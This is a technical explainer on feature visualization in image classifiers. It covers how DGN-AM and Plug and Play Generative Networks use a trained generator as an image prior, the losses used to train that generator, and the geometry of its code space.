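# Generator Networks as Image Priors for Activation Maximization: DGN-AM and Plug and Play Generative Networks

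## Units, preferred images, and why the search needs a prior

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what one part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks a unit, meaning one of the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output, and searches for an input that makes that number large. For a network that classifies photographs, the result is a picture that gives a clue to what the unit detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

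Early activation maximization on large image classifiers produced mostly noise or jumbled object parts. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, got near-realistic pictures by adjusting the input of a second network instead of the pixels. This second network, a generator, had learned to draw images from compact numerical codes. The method is called deep generator network activation maximization, or DGN-AM. Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN) followed in 2017, adding a learned model of which codes are plausible and a sampling rule that made the images more varied.

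### The network and its units

Most of the experiments use CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet, whose 2012 results made deep learning the standard approach to image classification. CaffeNet takes a color image of 227 × 227 pixels (154,587 numbers) and passes it through eight layers. The first five, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional, meaning that each slides a set of filters across the layer below and its output keeps a spatial layout. Conv5 has 256 filters and a 13 × 13 grid of positions, and each unit is one filter at one position. A pooling step then shrinks the grid to 6 × 6, which leaves the 9,216 numbers of pool5.

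The last three layers, fc6, fc7, and fc8, are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, and the spatial layout is not preserved. Fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. Fc8 has 1,000, one for each class in the 2012 ImageNet training set of about 1.3 million labeled photographs. The units in fc8 are the class units, and those in earlier layers are hidden units.

A class unit's raw value, its logit, can be any real number. The softmax function turns the thousand logits $a_j$ into probabilities that add up to one:

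$$s_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

A class's logit and its softmax probability can change independently. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and lowering the other 999 logits raises the class's probability without changing its own logit. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), the first to synthesize class images for ImageNet classifiers, maximized the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also tried maximizing the softmax probability, but the images looked worse.

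In their 2019 survey Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a numerical problem may have been to blame. The gradient of the softmax probability is

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x} = s_i\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

and the factor $s_i$ in front is tiny at the start of a search: about 0.001 if the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 classes. Taking the logarithm of the softmax removes that factor and keeps the competition between classes. The competition matters because a search on the logit alone can also excite the units of similar classes. An image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well.

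### Photographs or synthesis

The easy way to find a unit's preferred images is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started from this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the report that introduced activation maximization, but found it unclear how many images to keep and what those images have in common.

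If a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the response came from the mower, the grass, or both. If an image synthesized from scratch to excite the "lawn mower" unit also contains grass, that is some evidence that the unit has learned to use the grass. This inference holds only if the grass came from the unit and not from whatever else guided the search, and a generator trained on ImageNet photographs may add grass on its own. Another way to address the ambiguity is attribution, which the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* distinguishes from synthesis. Attribution methods identify which part of a given example is responsible for a response.

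Ranking can also hide part of what a unit does, because people commonly look at only the top nine photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a conv5 filter that responds most strongly to dog faces and has no flowers in its top nine. On live webcam video, the filter also responded to flowers printed on a blanket, and images synthesized for it partly showed this. Synthesis also works when only the developer has the training photographs.

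### Ascent without constraints

Write $a(x)$ for the unit's value on image $x$, with the network's weights frozen. Activation maximization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

Backpropagation, which in training gives the direction in which to change each weight, here gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The search starts from random noise or a blank image and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

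until the activation passes a threshold or the steps run out. The step size $\varepsilon_2$ is a matter of trial and error. (The subscript follows the PPGN paper, where $\varepsilon_1$ belongs to the prior.) The problem is non-convex, so the search can promise only a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image to a fixed overall size after each step, since otherwise the search could raise the activation of many units just by turning up the contrast.

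This produced legible patterns on the small networks of 2009, which were trained on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images, but it does not on ImageNet classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class's softmax probability until it reached 99.99%. The resulting pictures, which they called fooling images, were mostly unrecognizable. Evolving images by random mutation and selection, without gradients, also produced fooling images. With an encoding that favors regular patterns, this method reached a median confidence of 88.11% over the 1,000 classes, similar to what real photographs get.

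Their leading explanation is that a classifier trained on labeled photographs learns $p(y|x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. The classifier therefore divides the whole space of possible images into class regions. In a space of more than 150,000 dimensions, the region for "bell pepper" can be vastly larger than the part of it that photographs of peppers occupy. Gradient ascent goes wherever the activation rises, and nothing in the objective keeps it within that small part.

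Many of the evolved fooling images contain something distinctive of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white ground. Many also repeat an element, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the classifier's confidence in many cases dropped a little. They took this as a sign that the classifier had learned parts and textures more than whole objects, because a network that had learned the layout of a fox should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of ears. They also noted that a model of $p(x)$ might be harder to fool, but that generative models of the time did not scale well to data like ImageNet.

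### Hand-designed priors

The practical answer was to hold the search near natural-looking images with an image prior, which before 2016 mostly meant a penalty $R(x)$ written by hand:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Yosinski and colleagues used a more general version. After each gradient step, they applied an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular, $x \leftarrow r(x + \varepsilon_2\,\partial a/\partial x)$. This operation does not have to be the gradient of a penalty.

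The simplest such operation is L2 decay, $r(x) = (1-\theta)x$, which shrinks every pixel a little toward the average image and stops a few extreme values from dominating. Gaussian blur removes the fine, high-frequency patterns that unconstrained ascent tends to produce, but it also blurs real edges. Penalizing total variation, the sum of differences between neighboring pixels, suppresses the same noise and preserves sharp edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, combined total variation with jitter, a technique from Google's 2015 "Inceptionism" work that shifts the image by a random amount during the search. Jitter brought out larger and crisper structures in their example, a "tree frog" unit in AlexNet.

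Color needed a separate fix because the classifier constrains it so little. Wei, Zhou and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015) by shuffling a photograph's color channels and running an existing method for reconstructing an image from its pool5 values. The outputs had wildly different palettes, but their pool5 values differed from the original's by less than 1%. Wei and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance between each patch of the synthetic image and its nearest match in a database of real patches. In a reconstruction test, this cut the relative pixel error against the original photograph to 0.32, compared with 0.51 for the older method started from noise and 0.45 when it started from the same patches.

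These priors made the images much easier to read, but they constrain only single pixels or small neighborhoods, and two faults remained. One was repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without a complete ostrich. A gradient step toward "ostrich" can strengthen the ostrich already in the image or start another elsewhere, and the gradient mixes the two changes. Because each pixel changes independently, nothing coordinates distant parts of the image to produce a consistent number of birds.

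The other fault was that the images lacked variety. Erhan and colleagues ran nine random starts per unit and found that most led to roughly the same pattern. They considered this good news, since one dominant pattern would describe the unit well. Yosinski and colleagues hoped that the spread across starts would reveal which variations a unit ignores. But if a unit responds to several quite different things, a search that keeps returning one of them describes the unit incompletely, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

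### Facets

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called these different things facets. The "grocery store" unit in CaffeNet must respond to rows of produce and also to a storefront seen from the parking lot. Their guess was that ordinary ascent leaves the facet unspecified, so that different regions of the picture drift toward fragments of different ones. Their remedy was to change where the search starts:

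1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and compute each one's fc7 values.
2. Reduce these 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its center, and run activation maximization from that blurry average, with total variation and jitter as priors.

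The images for the pepper class showed a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for the movie theater class showed rows of seats and façades by day and by night. Colors and backgrounds looked much more natural than before. Some facets failed. For example, a cluster of stuffed peppers did not produce an image of stuffed peppers, perhaps because stuffing has little effect on the unit, or because whole peppers are much more common. Hidden units in conv1 and conv2 showed no noticeable facets, while those from conv3 upward showed increasingly different ones. A separate technique reduced the repeated fragments but did not eliminate them. It started from a heavily smoothed, blurry object and then updated the center of the image more than its edges.

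Nguyen and colleagues concluded that classifiers learn the global structure of objects, contrary to the 2014 suggestion that they learn mainly local parts. The evidence for this is weaker than the pictures make it look. An average of 15 similar photographs already contains a layout and a color scheme, and they suggest that this may be why the method works. But the resulting images often didn't follow the outlines left in the average and showed the object at a different scale. They call these observations inconclusive, which seems right. The method also needs the training photographs or another large image set, which removes one of the attractions of synthesis, and the user has to choose the number of facets.

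### Learning the prior instead

By 2016 there were better ways to obtain a prior than writing one by hand, and they drew on two kinds of network. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that turns an input into a code and a decoder trained to reconstruct the input from that code. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives a corrupted copy of the input, and the decoder has to produce the clean version.

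A generative adversarial network also has two parts, but they compete. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data. The generator is trained to make the discriminator err. In theory, training ends with the generator reproducing the data distribution and the discriminator outputting one half for every sample.

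DGN-AM uses CaffeNet, frozen and cut off at fc6, as its encoder. Its generator was trained, partly adversarially, to reconstruct images from fc6 values. The search runs over 4,096 fc6 values instead of 154,587 pixel values, and changing a single fc6 value can alter pixels across the whole image at once.

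## Training the generator to turn AlexNet features back into images

The DGN-AM generator came out of research into how much information about a photograph remains in the features that a classifier computes from it. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg studied this by training networks to turn those features back into images. They released the trained networks, and Nguyen and colleagues, including Dosovitskiy and Brox, used one as the prior for DGN-AM.

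### Why a pixel loss blurs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, froze CaffeNet and trained a second network $f$ to predict a photograph $x$ from its features $h$. The training loss was the squared pixel error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(h)\rVert^2$$

A classifier discards much of its input, so many different photographs could have produced nearly the same $h$, while $f$ outputs a single image for each $h$. Write $\mu$ for the average of all natural images that have the features $h$. For any output $c$,

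$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - c\rVert^2 \mid h\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2 \mid h\right] + \lVert \mu - c\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, so the loss is lowest when $c = \mu$. A network trained on pixel error therefore learns to output the average of the images that share the given features, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image. If the features determine where a dog is but not where each hair lies, the average is a blurry dog of roughly the right color.

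The blur was useful for their purpose because it shows which details the features don't determine. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers kept the photograph's colors and the approximate positions of large objects. In one test, they shifted the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and the network recovered the right color each time from the 1,000 fc8 values alone. The reconstruction error from fc6 was about twice the error from pool5. When they also let training adjust the CaffeNet weights, reconstructions from the fully connected layers improved greatly. Much of the detail was therefore lost because CaffeNet had learned to classify, not because 4,096 numbers are too few to hold it.

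They also studied how fc6 encodes information about the image. Each fc6 value is zero or positive because the layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When they set all the nonzero values in a code to one shared number, chosen to keep the vector's length the same, the reconstruction hardly changed. Zeroing a random half of the values damaged the reconstruction substantially, but zeroing the smallest half had little effect. They concluded that almost all the information about the image lies in which fc6 units are active, and that the exact values perhaps mainly indicate how important each unit is.

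### Three losses

The next year, in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) kept the frozen encoder and changed the loss. They started from the observation that two images can look alike even when their fine details are in different places, as long as the details have the same overall distribution. Pixel error is a poor measure of this similarity. In the first version of the paper, they give the example of a black-and-white zebra pattern, for which a plain gray image has half the Euclidean error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe width.

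Their method adds two more losses to the pixel loss. Write $E$ for CaffeNet cut off at fc6, $\phi$ for CaffeNet cut off at pool5, and $D$ for the discriminator. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Pass a batch of ImageNet photographs $x_i$ through $E$ and keep the fc6 values $h_i = E(x_i)$.
2. Feed each $h_i$ to the generator, which outputs an image $G(h_i)$.
3. Compare $G(h_i)$ with the original photograph in pixels and in pool5 features, and run it through $D$.
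4. Backpropagate the weighted sum of the three losses to the weights of $G$, and change only those.
5. Separately, update $D$ to get better at telling photographs from generated images.

The three losses are

$$L_{img} = \sum_i \lVert G(h_i) - x_i \rVert^2$$

$$L_{feat} = \sum_i \lVert \phi(G(h_i)) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{adv} = -\sum_i \log D(G(h_i))$$

where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that $x$ is real. The discriminator minimizes its own loss:

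$$L_{discr} = -\sum_i \left[\log D(x_i) + \log\left(1 - D(G(h_i))\right)\right]$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the combined loss by removing terms and inspecting reconstructions from fc6. With the pixel loss alone, the images were over-smoothed, as expected from the averaging argument. Adding only the adversarial loss made them sharp, but the objects no longer matched those in the photograph. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies those two losses, so the feature loss is needed to constrain the content.

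Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. For each photograph, many unnatural images have the same pool5 features. A generator that only has to match those features can produce any of these images, and in practice its output has high-frequency artifacts. The same weakness lets unconstrained activation maximization produce fooling images. The discriminator acts as a learned image prior that rules out most unnatural images.

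The pixel loss was the least important of the three losses. A generator trained without it produced images that looked similar to the full model's, although the first version of the paper mentions artifacts at the borders. Training was harder to tune without the pixel loss, because adversarial training tends to oscillate and the pixel loss provides a steady gradient.

The total loss is

$$L = 0.01\,L_{feat} + 100\,L_{adv} + 2\cdot 10^{-6}\,L_{img}$$

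These weights mostly correct for differences in scale, so the larger weight on the adversarial loss does not mean that it dominates. The pixel and feature losses are sums over thousands of values per image, whereas the adversarial loss is a single number.

Adding the new losses raised the error in pixels but reduced the error in CaffeNet's features. Dosovitskiy and Brox normalized the error so that picking a random test image as the reconstruction would give 100%. For fc6, the pixel loss alone, which produces blurry images, gave an error of 46% in pixels and 79% in features. All three losses together gave 55% and 48%. Low feature error is more useful than low pixel error for a network that will later be used to excite CaffeNet's units. An older method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which searches directly for pixels whose features match under a hand-written prior, reached 19% in features but 80%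 in pixels.

In another test, they passed a reconstruction through $E$ and $G$ repeatedly. The images began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds. The first version of the paper shows that reconstructions quickly diverge from the original when the generator is trained on pixels alone.

### The networks and the training run

$G$ begins with three fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, so every number they produce can depend on the whole fc6 code. $G$ rearranges the third layer's outputs into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. Six up-convolutional layers then each double the grid's width and height, up to 256 × 256, slightly larger than the 227 × 227 photographs. An up-convolutional layer places each input value in the top left corner of a 2 × 2 block that is otherwise zero, then applies a convolution, which fills the gaps. An ordinary convolutional layer follows each of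 the first three up-convolutional layers to give the network more capacity. Between layers, $G$ uses a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.3.

The DGN-AM paper and *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), the preprint of the 2017 PPGN paper, both list three fully connected layers and nine up-convolutional layers, rather than six. The nine probably include the three ordinary convolutions.

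The discriminator has five convolutional layers, then averages each channel over all positions in the image. Two fully connected layers turn the averages into two outputs, one for "real" and one for "generated". Because of the averaging, $D$ responds mostly to local statistics such as texture and edges, and much less to whether an animal has the right number of legs. In the first version of the paper, the discriminator used for inverting AlexNet also received the feature code, through two separate fully connected layers.

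Dosovitskiy and Brox trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, using an initial learning rate of 0.0002 and momentum settings of 0.9 and 0.999. Each batch held 64 images, and training ran for 500,000 to 1,000,000 batches, or about 25 to 50 passes through the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To keep the discriminator from outperforming the generator by too much, they paused its updates whenever the ratio $L_{discr}/L_{adv}$ fell below 0.1.

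For PPGN, Nguyen and colleagues trained new generators with nearly the same procedure. They ran the full million batches and, in most cases, added an opposite rule that paused the generator when the ratio rose above 10.

### Later tests of the losses

The supplement to the PPGN paper reports a second ablation, also on generators that map fc6 codes to images. Nguyen and colleagues began with the three losses above and a fourth that matches fc6 features. They judged each generator by decoding the codes of real photographs, without activation maximization.

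Dropping the adversarial loss made the images blurrier. "Plug and Play Generative Networks" then compares matching features at pool5, fc6, or both, and finds that pool5 alone gave the best images. It explains this by saying that matching fc6 pushes the generator to reproduce abstract, high-level properties of the photograph and neglect low-level ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox had also found pool5 the best layer to match in most cases. The best combination was thus the original one from 2016, which the main PPGN experiments use.

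Both ablations indicate that the adversarial loss is necessary, but images generated without it were described as noisy in 2016 and blurry in the PPGN paper. The PPGN comparison had an extra fc6 term, and the balance among the losses may also have differed. A strong pixel term would be expected to cause blur, and a strong feature term to cause noise. Both ablations were judged by eye, so their results may be partly subjective.

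In a related experiment, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021, *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*) trained generators with different sets of losses to invert the pool5 values of an ordinary AlexNet. They scored the reconstructions with PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, and LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images' features in a trained network and tracks human judgments of similarity fairly well.

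| Losses | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 17.56 | 0.624 |
| Pixel and feature | 14.46 | 0.713 |
| Pixel, feature and adversarial | 15.06 | 0.547 |

Training with the pixel loss alone gives the best pixel accuracy, as expected. Adding the feature loss without a discriminator (middle row) makes both scores worse, which fits the noisy images of 2016, and adding the discriminator gives the best perceptual score. LPIPS is itself a distance between network features, but it doesn't simply reward feature matching, since it got worse when only the feature loss was added. The evidence is indirect for DGN-AM, because these generators are smaller and start from pool5 instead of fc6. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also scored the released 2016 network on the same task. Its PSNR of 15.32 and LPIPS of 0.531 were close to the scores of their own three-loss generator.

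### A decoder with no distribution over its inputs

The generator looks like a generative model of photographs, but it lacks the known input distribution that such models normally have. In a standard generative adversarial network, the inputs come from a known distribution, usually a Gaussian, so new images can be made by drawing random vectors from it and running the generator. In a variational autoencoder, the inputs are codes that an encoder computes from images, and an extra loss pulls the distribution of these codes toward a Gaussian so that random draws are also valid inputs.

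$G$ had no such constraint. During training it received the fc6 codes of photographs, and no loss shaped or described the distribution of those codes. In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues therefore call these networks close to generative models but not true ones. There is no natural way to sample from $G$, and it provides no probability density for distinguishing plausible images from implausible ones.

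In their 2015 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox also generated images from random features, drawing each feature from a histogram of its values over 4,096 images. This assumes that the features are independent, which they call "a very strong and wrong assumption". The images had low contrast until the researchers doubled all the feature values. Samples from pool5 looked like abstract art. Those from the fully connected layers were considerably more realistic, though Dosovitskiy and Brox described them as only "somewhat" realistic. The networks had evidently learned a good deal about what images look like, but sampling features independently loses the combinations that make up a particular scene.

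In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried imposing a distribution on the codes. They trained the encoder along with the generator as a variational autoencoder, using the new losses, and generated images from codes sampled from a Gaussian. The samples had realistic local statistics but no global structure. They suggested combining the approach with a generative adversarial network to fix this.

The generator also gives only one image per code, although many photographs fit a given set of fc6 values. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding $G$ random noise alongside the code so that its output could vary, but found that this doesn't work. Each code in the training data comes with a single photograph, and none of the losses rewards producing more than one. All the variety in $G$'s output must therefore come from varying $h$.

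The missing distribution matters for activation maximization because the search can move $h$ anywhere, including to codes that no photograph would produce. $G$ still turns these codes into images, but its training did not cover them. Wang and Ponce, who studied the code space, describe this generator as highly expressive in fitting arbitrary patterns but not particularly photorealistic.

### Which directions in code space change the image

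A 4,096-dimensional space does not necessarily offer 4,096 independent ways of changing the picture. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) measured the actual number. They studied the released fc6 network, which they call FC6GAN, and several newer image generators.

Their idea is to measure distance between two codes by how different the resulting images are. Let $d(h_0, h)$ be the LPIPS distance between $G(h_0)$ and $G(h)$. For a small step $\delta$ away from $h_0$,

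$$d^2(h_0, h_0 + \delta) \approx \delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, equal up to a constant factor to the second derivatives of $d^2$ at $h_0$. This matrix is the metric at $h_0$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in code space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of each gives the rate at which the image changes along it. A step of length $s$ along eigenvector $i$ changes the squared image distance by $\lambda_i s^2$. If all the eigenvalues were equal, every direction would matter equally. If a few are large and the rest tiny, most directions barely affect the image.

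Along a random direction, the expected rate of change is the mean of all the eigenvalues. The share of the eigenvalue sum that belongs to a set of directions is therefore also their share of the squared image change that a small random step causes on average. Wang and Ponce counted how many of the 4,096 directions it takes to reach a given share:

| Share of the eigenvalue sum | Directions needed |
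|---|---|
| 99% | 297 |
| 99.9% | 502 |
| 99.99% | 661 |
| 99.999% | 848 |

About 7% of the directions account for 99% of the change, and the weakest 3,248 directions together account for a hundred-thousandth of it. Each direction is generally a mixture of many fc6 units, so this doesn't mean that more than 3,000 units have no effect. In the other generators, a small share of the directions also accounts for most of the change. In BigGAN, a much later generator trained on ImageNet, 10 of the 256 directions account for 99% of it.

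The uneven spread is easy to miss. A random direction contains a little of every eigenvector, so someone who tries a few random steps will see the image change at close to the mean rate each time and may conclude that the space is uniform.

The metric describes only the neighborhood of one code, so the important directions could be different elsewhere. To check, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how fast the image changes along the same directions at another code, and correlated those rates with the second code's eigenvalues. For the fc6 generator, the average correlation was 0.984 on a logarithmic scale and 0.600 on a linear one. The logarithmic figure compares orders of magnitude, so its high value means that directions with almost no effect at one code have almost no effect at others. The largest eigenvalues dominate the linear figure, and its lower value suggests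 that the ranking among the strongest directions varies between codes. Wang and Ponce note that the correlation also depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are, so a high value is partly due to that unevenness.

These results may not fully apply to the search in DGN-AM. The approximation holds for small steps, while a search may move far from its starting point. Wang and Ponce also sampled their codes at random, although this generator has no distribution that defines a typical random code. The codes of photographs could have a somewhat different geometry, though the strong agreement between positions makes a large difference less likely. Their test with human viewers, in which only 48.5% noticed any change along the weakest directions, used four other generators.

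Wang and Ponce performed activation maximization by searching the fc6 generator's input space for codes whose images excite AlexNet units. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that needs no gradients. Restricting the search to 500 dimensions did not lower the highest activations it reached compared with searching all 4,096.

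## Searching the generator's input for an image that excites a unit

Wang and Ponce searched the code space without gradients, as experimenters must when the target is a neuron in a living brain. DGN-AM has an easier task because it targets units in artificial networks whose weights are public, so backpropagation can supply the gradient, as it does when a search changes pixels directly. In DGN-AM, the gradient must also pass back through the generator to reach the code.

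### The loop

The unit belongs to a target network $C$. By default, $C$ is CaffeNet, which also served as the encoder when Dosovitskiy and Brox trained $G$, but it can be a different network. As before, $a(x)$ is the unit's value on image $x$. The search that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016 goes as follows:

1. Fill a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers with random values.
2. Run $h$ through $G$ to get an image, and crop the image from 256 × 256 pixels to the 227 × 227 that CaffeNet takes.
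3. Run the image through $C$ and read the unit's value, $a(G(h))$.
4. Backpropagate from the unit through $C$ to the image, which gives the gradient for each pixel.
5. Leave the pixels alone and continue backpropagating through $G$, which gives the direction in which each entry of $h$ would have to change.
6. Move $h$ a small step in that direction, shrink it slightly, and clip any entry that has left its allowed range.
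7. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps. The final $G(h)$ is the unit's preferred image.

The search changes only $h$ and keeps the weights of $G$ and $C$ fixed. For a class unit, $a$ is the logit, though PPGN later replaced it with the log of the softmax probability.

Steps 4 and 5 are the chain rule. Let $J$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which pixel $i$ changes when code entry $j$ changes. Then

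$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial h} = J^\top \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

For the cropped image, $J$ has more than 600 million entries, but backpropagation computes the product on the right without forming $J$. Each step therefore takes one forward and one backward pass through the two networks.

The loop is simple enough that other groups have reimplemented it. Kamitani Lab's *CNN preferred image (cnnpref)* (2018) starts from random noise and uses the released fc6 generator. It can use either gradient descent with momentum or L-BFGS, an optimizer that also estimates the curvature of the objective. Its example code reads a hidden unit's value before the ReLU. This is useful because a unit that the starting image fails to excite has a value and gradient of zero after the ReLU, which would give the search no direction to follow.

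### The penalty and the clipping

Nguyen and colleagues added two restrictions to keep $h$ closer to the codes of real photographs. The first is a penalty on the length of the code vector:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \left( a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert \right), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write the same search as an update rule. In terms of $a$, it is

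$$h_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,h_t + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, each step shrinks the whole code by 0.5% and then adds the gradient. An entry that received no gradient would fall to about 37% of its starting value in 200 steps, so random starting values that don't affect the unit's activation gradually fade.

The two formulas don't match exactly. The first penalizes the code's length, which would shorten the code by a fixed amount at each step, while shrinking by a fixed percentage corresponds to a penalty on the squared length. The difference probably matters little, because Nguyen and colleagues got qualitatively the same results without any shrinkage when they later reran DGN-AM to compare it with their new methods.

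The second restriction keeps each entry of $h$ within $[0, 3\sigma]$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding fc6 unit's values when the encoder processes the ImageNet validation photographs. The lower limit is zero because fc6 values are never negative. The upper limit keeps the search from raising a few entries far beyond the values photographs produce. Nguyen and colleagues report that this clipping improved the images substantially.

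Nguyen and colleagues call the clipping a "primitive prior" because it limits each fc6 unit separately, without restricting which units may be active together. It allows a code with all 4,096 entries close to their upper limits, although no photograph would produce one. This is a serious gap, since Dosovitskiy and Brox had found that almost all the information about an image lies in which fc6 units are active, rather than in how active they are. The L2 penalty doesn't close the gap, because it depends only on the overall length of the code. Nguyen and colleagues planned to replace these rules with a learned prior, which PPGN later supplied.

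### Settings chosen by eye

Nguyen and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$, the number of steps, and the step size by trying random combinations and keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They justify this by the method's purpose, which is to produce images that people can interpret.

An automatic criterion would have been more objective, but the obvious candidate, the unit's activation, did not correlate with how recognizable the image was. This suggests that the problem behind fooling images persists, in a milder form, in the generator's space.

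Because the settings are tuned to produce recognizable images, the final image has a high activation but not necessarily the highest that $G$ can generate. If a unit responded best to an unrecognizable pattern, the search would tend not to show it.

The tuned settings included a small number of steps and a step size that decreased during the run. Nguyen and colleagues later ran DGN-AM for much longer at a constant step size, and the images looked slightly worse than the published ones, so stopping early is part of why the published images look good.

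### What the generator does to the gradient

A small linear example, which isn't from any of the papers, shows how the detour through $G$ changes the search. Suppose that an image has three pixels, a code has two entries, and the generator is

$$G(h) = (h_1,\; h_1,\; 0.1\,h_2)$$

This generator always gives the first two pixels the same value, and it draws the third only faintly. Let the unit weigh the pixels by $w = (2, 0, 1)$, so that

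$$a(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$$

The second pixel has no effect on the unit. Pixel ascent follows the gradient of $a$, which is $w$, so every step moves the image along $(2, 0, 1)$.

Code ascent works on $a(G(h)) = 2h_1 + 0.1\,h_2$, whose gradient with respect to the code is $(2, 0.1)$. Feeding this change of code through the generator moves the image along

$$GG^\top w = (2,\; 2,\; 0.01)$$

where $G$ now also stands for the generator's 3 × 2 matrix.

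The second pixel now rises as fast as the first, although it has no effect on the unit, because the generator can't change one without the other. The third pixel does raise the unit's value, but it now rises at a rate of 0.01 instead of 1. The factor of 0.1 applies twice, shrinking both the gradient passed back to the code and the code's effect on the image.

For a small step size $\varepsilon$, pixel ascent raises the unit's activation $a$ by $5\varepsilon$ per step and code ascent raises it by $4.01\varepsilon$. The two searches therefore look similar from the activation alone, even though their images differ in two of their three pixels.

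If the first two pixels are parts of the same bird, this coupling makes the bird coherent. It could also lead a generator to put grass under a lawn mower even if the unit ignores grass. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the image alone can't show whether the unit responds to the grass. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in separate experiments that kept the generator and changed what the classifier had learned.

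In the real method, the image moves along $JJ^\top \partial a/\partial x$, and $J$ changes as $h$ moves. Wang and Ponce's measurements indicate how strong the effect could be. The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are the squares of the factors by which the generator stretches different code directions, just as 0.1 became 0.01 in the example. About 7% of the directions account for nearly all of the change in the image, so the search should strongly favor the image changes those directions produce. Wang and Ponce measured image change with LPIPS instead of pixel differences, so their matrix is not exactly $J^\top J$. But the two measures gave nearly the same matrices in the three other generators where they compared them, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

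Dividing the step along each direction by its eigenvalue would correct for the uneven stretching. In the example, the image would then move along $(1, 1, 1)$, the closest this generator can come to $(2, 0, 1)$. The third pixel would rise, but the second would still rise with the first because the generator always changes those two together. DGN-AM has no such correction, but Wang and Ponce built a related one into their evolutionary search by taking smaller steps along directions that change the image faster. In BigGAN's code space, the corrected search consistently reached higher activations than the standard one.

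The example also shows why the number of steps matters. Both entries of the code gradient are positive, so with clipping and no penalty, a long enough search would push both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to their upper limits. A search that stops early has moved $h_1$ twenty times as far as $h_2$, and its image shows almost nothing in the third pixel. Real networks aren't linear, but the features that the generator draws most readily may also appear first in them, which would partly explain why early stopping affects how the images look.

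### Which layer to invert

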